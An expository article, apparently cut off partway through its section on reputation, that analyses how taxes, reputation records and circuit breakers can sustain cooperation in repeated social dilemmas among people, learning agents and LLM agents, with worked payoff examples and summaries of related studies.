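# Taxes, Reputation and Circuit Breakers as Ways to Sustain Cooperation Among Agents

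## Repeated social dilemmas and what a governor can change

In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, though all would be better off if all cooperated. An agent defects when it benefits itself at the others' expense, such as by free-riding on a shared fund or by accepting goods and sending nothing back. An agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Economists and political scientists have long studied these dilemmas in fisheries, irrigation systems and trade. Computer scientists have studied them in populations of programs since Robert Axelrod's tournaments around 1980. Much of the recent work uses agents built on large language models (LLMs).

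A governor is whoever sets the rules under which the agents interact, such as a state, the operator of a trading platform, or the designer of a simulation. It can charge agents for the harm they do, publish records of their past behavior, or suspend those that misbehave. Whether any of these measures makes cooperation worthwhile for the agents depends on the game, whether they interact again, and whether they respond to incentives.

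### Two games

In the donation game, two agents simultaneously choose whether to pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b > c > 0. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) treats it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are the temptation to defect (T), the reward of mutual cooperation (R), the punishment of mutual defection (P) and the "sucker's payoff" (S), with T > R > P > S.

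| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = b − c | S = −c |
| Agent defects | T = b | P = 0 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares cooperation mechanisms on LLM agents, sets b to twice c. With c = 1 and b = 2, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If its partner defects, it gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by c in both cases, so the agent doesn't need to guess what its partner will do. Both agents defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

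The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four agents hold 10 units each, and every unit that one of them contributes returns 0.4 to all four. An agent's payoff is therefore 10, minus its own contribution, plus 0.4 times the total contribution. If every agent gives all or nothing, the outcomes are these:

| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each free-rider | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
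| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent that stops contributing gains 6 and lowers the group's total by 6, however many others contribute. Each agent gets back 0.4 per token contributed because the pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among four agents. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) calls 1.6 the typical multiplier, and *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the same multiplier and group size, with 20 tokens per agent. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the general rule that the multiplier must be greater than 1, so that contributing raises the group's total, and less than the group size, so that each agent still ends up with more by keeping its tokens.

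An externality is a cost or benefit of an agent's action that falls on others instead of the agent. In the public goods game, an agent that withholds one unit gains 0.6, and the other three agents lose a total of 1.2. In the donation game, a defector saves c, and its partner does not receive b.

Welfare is the sum of the agents' payoffs, so it ranges from 40 to 64 in the table. If a governor takes 1 unit from each of four full contributors, the agents' payoffs add up to 60, but the other 4 units still exist. A study that leaves them out will report a transfer as a loss of welfare. Punishment, by contrast, destroys value. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, an agent could spend one token to remove three from another agent, and all four tokens vanished.

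### How repetition with the same partner changes the choice

Two agents that interact repeatedly can base their choices on what they did in earlier rounds. The simplest such strategy is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent puts on the next round relative to the present one. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) interprets δ as the probability that the interaction continues.

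Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once and P ever after:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower one. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

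δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the donation game the right-hand side is c/b. With c = 1 and b = 2, cooperation requires the agents to expect another round with a probability of at least one half. Defection is worth 2 whatever the value of δ, while steady cooperation is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 but only about 1.67 at δ = 0.4, where defection is the better choice. The public goods game happens to have the same threshold if all four agents play grim trigger, since (22 − 16)/(22 − 10) is also one half.

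The same condition can take another form, which is useful for comparing mechanisms:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × δ / (1 − δ).

The left side is the one-time gain from defecting, and the right side is the loss in each later round, added up over the expected future.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by cooperating alone. Both agents must also be patient. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) starts from the result that two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium only if each player's discount factor meets the threshold.

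The end of the game must also be uncertain. If both agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Tewolde and colleagues therefore flip a biased coin after each round to decide whether another follows. Not every theorist accepts the backward argument. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proposes a nonstandard solution concept in which a player follows its rule with the same probability at every point of the game. Under this concept, grim trigger survives a known horizon of three rounds or more when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The inequality above cannot explain cooperation among agents that know when the game ends, such as those in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, whose prompts state the number of rounds.

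### Why it fails among strangers and in crowds

The derivation assumes that the victim of a defection is also the defector's next partner. Suppose instead that N agents form random pairs in each round, and that each agent remembers only what others did to it. A defector then loses future cooperation from only one of the other N − 1 agents, so the loss on the right-hand side is divided by N − 1. With c = 1 and b = 2, the condition becomes δ ≥ (N − 1)/N, so δ must be at least 0.5 for 2 agents, 0.91 for 11 and 0.99 for 101. Tewolde and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments, where the cooperation that LLM agents sustained through repetition fell drastically when their partners varied.

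Missing or late information has a similar effect. If a partner notices only half of all defections, the expected loss halves and the threshold in the example rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Delay also raises the threshold. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2021) analyses a version of grim trigger that responds only to the round before last. The threshold becomes the square root of (T − R)/(T − P), about 0.71 in the example, because a defector can collect T in two rounds before the partner reacts.

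Cooperation is more fragile in large groups, even though the required δ rises only from 0.5 to 0.6 when a group grows from 4 members to 16 with the multiplier fixed at 1.6. The only punishment inside the public goods game is to stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors as much as the free-rider, and one impatient member is enough to trigger it. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of being patient enough, all members are patient enough about 66 per cent of the time in a group of four and about 19 per cent of the time in a group of sixteen.

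The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, draws the same prediction from repeated-game theory: cooperation gets harder as groups grow and as migration shortens their members' time horizons. It adds that field studies by the political economist Elinor Ostrom largely support this prediction. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2010) reports that her team coded dozens of fisheries and irrigation systems and found none in which the users applied grim trigger. Lasting systems had active monitoring and sanctions that started low and rose for repeat offenders. Grim trigger is therefore better read as a bound than as a description of behaviour. Permanent defection is the worst that a partner can inflict within the donation game, so if the threat of it cannot sustain mutual cooperation, no milder threat can.

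### What a governor can change

A governor can go beyond that bound because it can change the game. A lever is one adjustable governance mechanism in a simulation, such as a tax rate or a suspension threshold. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) presents SWARM, a simulation framework built around a set of such levers. Ostrom sorts the rules of real institutions into seven types by the part of a situation each affects, and three of those types match the mechanisms here.

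Payoff rules attach penalties and rewards to acts. A corrective tax is a payoff rule that rises with the harm an act does to others. It reduces T, and so the one-time gain from defecting, if the governor can measure the harm and sets the rate high enough. Information rules determine who knows what. A reputation score, a number that summarises an agent's past conduct, lets strangers respond to a defection they did not suffer, and can restore the future loss that random matching had diluted. Boundary rules determine who may enter and who must leave. A circuit breaker automatically suspends an agent, or halts the whole system, when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. If an agent's suspension is permanent, its payoff from exclusion replaces P in the condition for cooperation. The threat of suspension can deter a sufficiently patient agent whenever that payoff is below R, but it lowers the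 required δ below that of grim trigger only if the payoff is below P.

According to the Academy, the economist Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that corrective taxes work perfectly only in a world without transaction costs, where the parties could reach an efficient agreement without a government. Ostrom objects that outsiders often know less than the people they regulate. In her sample, 18 of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than among the government-run ones. The comparison is observational, and farmers may have organised themselves where the task was easier, but it still weighs against assuming that a governor knows which setting is right.

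### Kinds of simulated agent

A lever's effect in a simulation depends heavily on how the agents choose their actions. A scripted agent follows a fixed rule and does not respond to incentives, so a scripted defector keeps defecting after it is fined. Aiersilan and Savitt used mostly scripted agents, of types such as honest, opportunistic and deceptive, and they acknowledge that their agents treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties".

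In an evolving population, individuals also keep their rules, but rules that earn more become more common. Researchers usually model this with replicator dynamics, in which a rule's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) uses them to model competition between unconditional defectors and players of either grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. In the donation game with c = 1, b = 2 and δ = 0.9, a grim-trigger player earns 10 against its own kind and −1 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 against grim trigger and 0 against another defector. If x is the share of grim-trigger players, they earn 11x − 1 on average and the defectors earn 2x. The same incentives therefore lead to full cooperation if x starts above one ninth and to full defection if it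 starts below.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, observes its rewards and comes to favour the actions that earned higher rewards. It may never find an equilibrium that exists in theory. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) describe earlier work in which learners settled into inefficient outcomes despite having a central reputation scheme that should theoretically have kept cooperation stable.

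A language-model agent reads a description of the rules and answers in text. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an LLM can therefore act under a new mechanism after reading about it, whereas a researcher must build a scripted or reinforcement-learning agent for each mechanism. However, an LLM agent's behaviour varies with the model and the prompt. In single rounds without any mechanism, all six models in *CoopEval* defected throughout. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game in which they could join an institution that allowed punishment and reward. Results differed greatly between models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed 5.4. The study's prompts named no goal, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these levels are a poor guide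 to newer models or to agents told to maximise profit.

Evolving populations, reinforcement learners and language models all count as adaptive here because their behaviour changes in response to payoffs. In an evolving population, the change happens between generations.

### Deterrence and removal

A lever works by deterrence when an agent that would have defected cooperates to avoid the lever's consequences. This requires adaptive agents. A lever works by removal when it excludes a defector whose behavior hasn't changed, so removal also works on scripted agents. A tax works mainly by deterrence. Suspension can work both ways, and so can reputation, since other agents may shun a partner with a bad record whether or not it would reform.

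Deterring a free-rider and removing one lead to different results, even when both succeed. In the public goods game with three contributors and one free-rider, welfare is 58. Deterring the free-rider means all four agents contribute, which raises welfare to 64. If the free-rider is removed and the remaining three share the pot, each of them gets 16 instead of 12, but welfare falls to 48 because the removed agent no longer earns anything. If the good cannot be divided among fewer users, so that each unit still returns 0.4 to each agent present, the three still get 12 each and the removal helps nobody. A successful suspension could therefore look like a failure in a study that reports only total welfare, and a harmful one could look like a success if the study reports only how the remaining agents behave.

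An experiment's design often determines which methods of protecting cooperation can work. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, ran a barter market of 18 LLM agents, told each to maximise only its own utility, and added up to 16 hardcoded troublemakers over 200 rounds. Fines and bad scores could not change the troublemakers' behaviour, but keeping them out or steering trade away from them could still protect the traders. A fine or a bad score might still deter the 18 traders from cheating one another. Ng and Shen also tested mechanisms that secure the exchange itself: binding contracts, which make a party in breach pay the victim, and a neutral mediator that can carry out a trade so that both sides deliver. In a second phase, they replaced the fixed scripts with LLM-driven attackers and revised the attackers' prompts through six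 versions to find the most damaging one. These attackers can adapt, but because their purpose is to cause damage, a penalty large enough to deter a profit-seeking trader may not deter them.

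## Taxes: when a charge changes the choice and when it only adds a cost

A charge deters a payoff-seeking agent only if the agent would pay less by behaving better. Many of the charges that researchers call taxes do not meet this condition. The four-agent public goods game shows how four kinds of charge differ.

### Four charges in the public goods game

If the governor sets a corrective tax of t for every unit withheld, an agent gains 0.6 − t by withholding a unit, so contributing becomes the better choice once t exceeds 0.6. At t = 0.7, a lone free-rider gets 15 instead of 22, which is less than the 16 it would get by contributing. A corrective tax that works perfectly raises no revenue, because agents that contribute everything owe nothing.

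A flat transaction tax charges every agent the same fee for taking part in a round, whatever the agent does. With a fee of 2, the free-rider gets 20 and a member of a fully cooperating group gets 14. The difference is still 6, as it is with any other flat fee.

A proportional levy takes a share of each agent's payoff. A 10 per cent levy reduces the free-rider's advantage to 5.4, and no rate below 100 per cent removes it.

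An enforcement levy pays someone to punish free-riders. Suppose four agents each pay 1, and the 4 units pay a monitor that fines a full free-rider 8. Everybody pays the levy whether or not they free-ride, so it has no effect on that choice. The fine turns the advantage of free-riding from 6 into a disadvantage of 2.

| Charge | Each agent, if all four contribute | Lone free-rider | Advantage of free-riding |
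|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| 0.7 per unit withheld | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| 1.2 per unit withheld | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| Flat fee of 2 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| 10% of payoff | 14.4 | 19.8 | 5.4 |
| Levy of 1 that funds a fine of 8 | 15 | 13 | −2 |

The flat fee and the proportional levy do not make cooperation easier to sustain in a repeated game either. Without any charge, grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation. A flat fee leaves that threshold unchanged because it lowers every payoff equally. The 10 per cent levy also leaves it unchanged because it takes the same share of the present gain from defecting as of the future loss. A corrective tax of 0.3 per unit is too low to change the best choice in a single round, but it lowers the free-rider's payoff from 22 to 19 and the payoff of mutual defection from 10 to 7. The threshold falls to (19 − 16)/(19 − 7),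 or 0.25.

A flat fee does affect whether agents take part. Suppose an agent can avoid the fee by leaving with its 10 units. If everyone cooperates fully, each agent gets 16 minus the fee, so they leave if the fee exceeds 6. In a group with three contributors and one free-rider, the contributors get 12 minus the fee and leave if it exceeds 2, while the free-rider leaves only if it exceeds 12. A fee meant to discourage bad conduct can therefore drive out the contributors first.

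### Where the revenue goes

Returning the revenue to the agents can change their incentives as well as their total payoffs. An equal rebate of a flat fee cancels the fee. An equal rebate of a corrective tax returns a quarter of each payment to the agent that made it, so the effective rate is 0.75t and the governor must charge more than 0.8 per unit instead of more than 0.6. If each agent's payment goes only to the other three, the threshold stays at 0.6. In that case, at a rate of 1.2, a lone free-rider pays 12 and each contributor receives 4, which restores each contributor's payoff to the 16 it would have had if everyone had contributed.

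The rebate matters most for the proportional levy, because it gives every agent a stake in the group's total. If the levy takes a share s of all payoffs and splits the revenue equally, the advantage of free-riding becomes 6 − 7.5s, which is 5.25 at 10 per cent and zero at 80 per cent. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when the levy is above 80 per cent, whereas without the rebate no proportional levy could make it so.

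Leaving the revenue out of welfare is especially misleading when agents ignore the tax, as scripted agents such as those in SWARM do. If the lone free-rider keeps free-riding under a tax of 1.2 per unit, the agents' total payoff is 46 instead of 58, but the governor collects the 12 they lose.

### The case for corrective taxes, premise by premise

Corrective taxes are also called Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his example of industrial smoke, which harms a factory's neighbours but is ignored by its owner. A tax equal to the harm an act does to others makes its effect on the person who acts match its effect on everyone combined. In the public goods game, withholding a unit reduces the combined payoff of the other three agents by 1.2. With a tax of 1.2 per withheld unit, withholding one changes the agent's own payoff by 0.6 − 1.2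 = −0.6, which is also the change in the group's total.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which compares game theory with reinforcement learning, applies this reasoning to learning agents. When independent learners do worse than a central planner would, they are following their rewards, so closing the gap requires a toll rather than a better optimiser. In the untaxed public goods game, an agent that learns faster just starts free-riding sooner.

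The argument assumes that the governor can measure the harm, trace it to an agent and price it correctly, and that the agent will respond to the charge.

The governor may miss some of the harm or measure it inaccurately. If it notices only half of the withheld units, it must charge more than 1.2 for each one it notices. Random error is less of a problem when the governor can learn. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner sets incentives for one season, then uses a noisy record of what the agents did to set the next season's. But repetition will not correct a record that the agents have falsified.

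Harm is hard to attribute when several agents cause it together. In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) test learned taxes on the Escape Room game, where one of three agents earns 10 by opening a door, but only if the other two pull levers at a cost of 1 each. If neither pulls, the marginal harm of each agent's inaction is zero, because pulling one lever would not have been enough to open the door. Hua and colleagues instead compare total welfare when everyone acts optimally with total welfare when one agent deviates. This holds each agent that doesn't pull responsible for the whole loss and so restores the incentive to pull. However, the charges add up to more than the loss, and the governor has to know what the optimum would have been. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) considers payments based on estimated Shapley values,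 which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. It leaves open whether such estimates would preserve the right incentives among LLM agents.

The exact tax rate matters less in the public goods game than in most settings, since any rate above 0.6 leads identical agents to contribute everything. Suppose instead that agents' costs differ, and that contributing a unit costs an agent k. The group gains 1.6 from the unit, so the agent should contribute if k is below 1.6. It will contribute if k − 0.4 is below the tax rate, so the two conditions match only at a rate of 1.2. At 0.7, agents with costs between 1.1 and 1.6 withhold units worth contributing. At 2, agents with costs between 1.6 and 2.4 contribute units that cost more than they return. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes the first error in market terms, where part of the externality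 remains unpriced if the tax underestimates the marginal external cost.

The definition used by Hua and colleagues shows how easily a price can go wrong. It measures the fall in total welfare, which subtracts the deviating agent's own gain from the harm to the others. A lone free-rider in the public goods game costs the others 12 but lowers the total by only 6. A charge of 6 leaves it with 16, the same as it would have had by contributing, so it has no reason to prefer either. (The printed formula also adds this amount to the agent's reward. A tax must subtract it, and the paper's example, in which cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, makes sense only with the opposite sign.)

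A governor that does not know the agents' costs may be able to learn them. The planner in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) infers each agent's type from its responses to different incentive rates while steering it towards the desired behaviour. The method assumes that each agent gives its best response to the current rate, which the paper acknowledges is an idealisation. A far-sighted agent might instead respond falsely at first to get a better rate later.

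Whether agents respond to a tax or subsidy depends on what kind of agents they are. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent moves along a line and chooses among a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slower one that pollutes less, and a costly detour that reduces accumulated pollution. Without a subsidy, it overwhelmingly chose the fast action. When a principal offered a simple subsidy, the agent took the detour more often early in each episode, and average welfare rose significantly. The experiment measures welfare as the sum of the agent's and the principal's rewards, so the subsidy cancels out and cannot itself explain the rise.

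Researchers cannot assume that LLM agents will respond to penalties as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave LLM agents a public goods game in which they could pay to sanction one another. This option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments used for comparison, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens among the LLM agents, depending on the model's size. The study tested sanctions by peers, so it does not show that LLM agents would ignore a tax announced by a governor.

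### Asking the agents what a public good is worth

A governor that funds a public good needs to know how much the agents value it. If the governor asks them and charges more to those who report a higher value, they have a reason to understate how much they value the good. Economists have designed taxes that weaken or remove that reason.

In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports its valuation, the governor picks the option with the highest reported total, and each agent pays for the loss it imposes on the others. Suppose three agents would split the cost of a project at 30 each, and value it at 50, 30 and 20. Their net values are 20, 0 and −10, which total 10, so the project goes ahead. Without the first agent, the total would be −10 and the governor would reject the project. The first agent therefore pays an extra 10, the loss that approval causes the other two, and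 still gains 10 overall. Exaggerating would not change its payment, and reporting a value below 40 would block a project that benefits it.

If the governor promises to return the extra 10 to the other two agents, they may gain by changing their reports to increase that amount. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* notes that VCG mechanisms generally do not balance the budget. It also lists the conditions that the truth-telling result requires, including exact welfare maximisation and utility that is linear in money, and does not claim that the guarantee carries over to LLM agents.

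The Groves-Ledyard mechanism balances the budget and doesn't ask for valuations at all. Each agent i sends a number mᵢ, the amount it wants to add to the public good, and the governor provides the sum, y. With n agents and a cost of κ per unit, agent i pays

κy/n + (γ/2) × [ ((n − 1)/n) × (mᵢ − μᵢ)² − σᵢ² ].

The first term is an equal share of the cost. In the brackets, μᵢ is the average of the other agents' numbers and σᵢ² is their variance. The agent therefore pays a penalty if its number differs from that average, and receives a refund that it cannot influence. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. If every agent gives its best response to the others, the result is efficient. The governor needs to know only the numbers and the cost.

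Healy (2005), in *Institutions, Incentives and Behavior*, tested whether people reach such equilibria when they play repeatedly. He compared five mechanisms, each with four groups of five Caltech undergraduates. Every group played 50 periods, and each participant knew only their own valuation. The efficient quantity of the public good was 4.81 units. Providing none would have yielded about 71 per cent of the maximum welfare.

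| Mechanism | What each participant pays | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | The cost of the units they add | Too little of the good |
| Proportional tax | An equal share of the total cost | Too much of the good |
| Groves-Ledyard | An equal share plus the penalty above | Close to equilibrium; second most efficient |
| Walker | The total times a personal price, which two other participants' messages determine | Unstable; often no better than providing nothing |
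| VCG | An equal share plus the loss imposed on the others | Most efficient |

The proportional tax led to too much of the good because a participant who wanted more could order it while paying only a fifth of the cost. In theory, the Walker mechanism has excellent equilibria, in which everyone is guaranteed to be better off than with no public good. But its efficiency was not significantly higher than that of providing nothing in 38 of the 50 periods, and was significantly lower in four. When the members of a group of five play simple best responses, a deviation from the Walker equilibrium can grow about fourfold from one period to the next.

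Healy found that participants behaved roughly as if they were responding to the average of the last five periods. This favours mechanisms in which such adjustment leads to the equilibrium, and whether it does so is a useful test for any tax on learning agents. His ranking of the mechanisms is less secure, since he warns that it may depend on his parameters, which set γ high enough to make the Groves-Ledyard mechanism stable and kept the predicted waste from VCG payments below 1 per cent. Only half of the VCG reports were truthful, but most of the others earned the same payoff as truthful ones would have.

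These mechanisms can reduce what a governor must know, but they still need someone to enforce the payments. In another chapter, Healy supposes that an agent can withhold its payment and still enjoy whatever the others fund. In the public goods game, such a free-rider keeps its 10 units and receives another 12. Healy proves that as an economy grows by adding copies of its existing agents, the only outcome from which no agent wants to opt out approaches one where nobody contributes.

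*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises an objection specific to language models. VCG assumes that an agent has one true valuation, but the same LLM can rank outcomes differently under different prompts. The paper proves that for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes truthful reporting strictly worse than lying. It does not show that such prompts are common. The objection seems most serious for agents that change roles, and less serious for an agent whose operator gives it one fixed objective and judges it by that objective.

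### Tax schedules learned in simulation

A governor that cannot derive the right tax can search for one by trial and error. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) did this in *The AI Economist*, using reinforcement learning to train both the agents and the planner that taxed them. Four or ten agents gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. The planner set a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divided the revenue equally among the agents. Training was unstable because each side's best policy changed as the other learned, so the researchers exposed the agents to random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

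In a first test, on a simpler economy of 100 agents that each made one decision, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, a standard result on optimal income taxes. In the trading economy with four agents, it outperformed the formula by over 8 per cent on a measure of total utility weighted towards low incomes, and by over 12 per cent on the product of equality and productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. Saez's formula assumes that one agent's response to a tax does not affect another's income. But in this economy, a higher tax on the top builder led it to buy fewer materials, which lowered the incomes of agents in much lower brackets.

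High earners also learned to avoid tax by shifting work between tax years so that more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. Under a hypothetical schedule that taxes the first 100 coins at 40 per cent and anything above that at 10 per cent, an agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50. The planner's schedule made this kind of avoidance possible because its highest rates were in the middle brackets. The researchers did not observe it under a progressive schedule modelled on US federal taxes. The planner's schedule raised welfare despite the avoidance, but the agents could avoid tax only in ways the simulation allowed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the welfare ranking depends on the absence of other responses and on which definition of welfare the planner maximises.

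Zheng and colleagues taxed income to redistribute it, whereas *LOPT* is closer to a corrective tax, which is meant to deter harm. Its planner observes the whole environment and every agent's actions, sets a tax rate and an allowance for each agent, and learns to maximise the sum of their rewards. Another term in its training keeps taxes and allowances roughly in balance. Besides the Escape Room, Hua and colleagues used Cleanup, where agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they harvest, but apples stop growing if nobody does the unrewarded work of removing waste.

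In the Escape Room, selfish learners failed completely without the tax. With the learned tax, every agent took its position in a single step and the group reached the best possible total. In Cleanup with two agents, the tax came close to the best total on both maps tested, while LIO, a rival method in which agents learn to reward one another, failed to find efficient behaviour. With five agents on a larger map, one cleaned full-time and received a large allowance, two alternated between cleaning and harvesting, and two harvested and paid heavy taxes. This is good evidence that a corrective tax can make selfish learners cooperate. However, the planner sees everything, so it does not face the problems of measurement and attribution, and the proof that its tax approximates the ideal one ignores the agents' influence on one another.

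*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li et al., 2025) replaced the learners with language models. One hundred workers, all run on the small model Llama-3.1-8B with personas based on US census data, chose how many hours to work. An LLM planner adjusted the rates of seven tax brackets, and the workers shared the revenue equally. The planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the current US schedule, and a schedule found by grid search around the planner's solution raised it by 114 per cent. According to the abstract, the method improves on Saez's approach, but the schedule labelled Saez did better in both of the paper's main comparisons.

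The size of the gain over the US schedule should also be treated with caution. Each worker in that test judged whether it was satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker lost a fixed amount of utility, calibrated so that one badly set bracket would halve its utility. Part of the gain may therefore come from rates that suited the personas' stated opinions. The workers also had help finding their responses, since a worker's prompt could include the message that its last reduction in hours had lowered its utility and that it should work more.

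The experiment is more informative about how often taxes should change. When the planner changed them every 8 steps, the economy reached only 62 per cent of its best welfare, because workers had no time to adjust. It reached 90 per cent when taxes changed every 128 steps, and longer intervals brought no further improvement. Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In one society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other, and the third worker's utility stayed about a quarter below theirs.

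Later work has mostly improved the planner. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that an LLM planner increased equality without substantially reducing productivity. In *Economic World Model* (2026), an LLM proposes several policies and tests them in a simulated economy before choosing one. This raised its reward by about 6 per cent over choosing directly, both with and without an epidemic, and it generally chose lower income taxes. The LLM's goal was GDP, so the result is about fiscal planning rather than controlling harmful conduct.

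### Levies that pay for punishment

Punishment can make contributing worthwhile, but someone has to fund it. Suppose one of the four agents in the public goods game spends 2 units per round to monitor and punish. If this deters all free-riding, the punisher gets 14 and the other contributors get 16 each. In an evolving population, punishers would become rarer until free-riding became profitable again. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) calls this the second-order free-rider problem, since an agent can cooperate in the game and leave others to fund the punishment.

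A levy removes the advantage of staying out of enforcement. If all four agents pay 0.5 and the punisher receives the 2 units, each ends up with 15.5. *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (2021) tested the idea in an evolving population on a grid, where neighbours formed groups of five and agents tended to imitate more successful neighbours. Everyone paid a tax that only the punishers received, and the punishers did not contribute to the public good. The multiplier was 3, too low for cooperation to survive unaided. The tax made it possible for punishers and cooperators to coexist, whereas all agents became defectors without it. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) extends the model with punishers that also contribute.

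The levy determines who pays for enforcement, but enforcement must still benefit the group more than it costs. Deterring one free-rider in the public goods game raises welfare from 58 to 64, so a governor that spends more than 6 on it makes the group worse off. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* adds that punishment is likely to fail when its cost exceeds the fine, even if every cooperator pays a share. The levy must also be compulsory, because otherwise an agent can free-ride on enforcement by refusing to pay while others fund the punisher.

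The money also has to go to someone who punishes the right agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish higher contributors more heavily. The paper attributes the fall in cooperation to the economic cost of sanctions. A levy could cover that cost, but reimbursing these agents would also make it cheaper for them to punish contributors, so the governor would first have to restrict whom they may fine.

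## Reputation: how a record of past conduct makes cooperation pay

Whereas a corrective tax penalizes defection at once, a record of past conduct lets agents that the defector never harmed refuse to cooperate with it later. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps those who have helped others, and third parties help it in return. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) distinguishes indirect reciprocity from "paying it forward", in which an agent that has received help then helps someone else.

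### How much partners must know

Suppose agents play the donation game with a new partner in every round. An agent's record shows whether it cooperated in its last round, and its partner knows this record with probability q. Agents cooperate unless they know that their partner's record is bad.

An agent that always cooperates pays c and receives b in each round. An agent that always defects pays nothing, but after the first round it receives b only from partners that don't know its record, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Cooperating pays more if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

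q > c/b.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, gave this condition for indirect reciprocity to be stable. With c = 1 and b = 2, partners must know the record more than half of the time. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) points out that the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with q in place of the genetic relatedness between two animals.

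An agent with discount factor δ saves c now by defecting but loses qb in the next round, so it cooperates if δqb ≥ c. At δ = 0.9, q must be at least 0.56. If everyone knows everyone's record (q = 1), a δ of 0.5 is enough for a population of any size. Without records, 101 agents need a δ of 0.99.

Agents must act on the records as well as know them. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* notes that in a population without defectors, agents that check records earn the same as agents that cooperate with everybody, so agents that check can become rare by chance. If only a share d of the population checks, the condition becomes dq > c/b. In the example, defectors do better than cooperators once fewer than half of the agents check, even if every record is public. Sigmund (2012) similarly points out that people would have little reason to seek a good image if everyone received the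 same treatment.

### How to score a justified refusal

Image scoring rates an agent only by its own actions. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) describes Nowak and Sigmund's version, in which an agent's score rises by one point each time it helps and falls by one each time it refuses. The derivation above uses a simpler form, in which the agent's record is either good or bad.

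An agent damages its own record when it refuses to help a defector. At δ = 0.9 and q = 1, refusing raises the agent's payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 1.8 in the next round, so an agent that maximises its payoff would help the defector. The same condition, δqb > c, makes it worthwhile to help both good and bad partners, so the threat of refusal that was supposed to deter defection is not credible.

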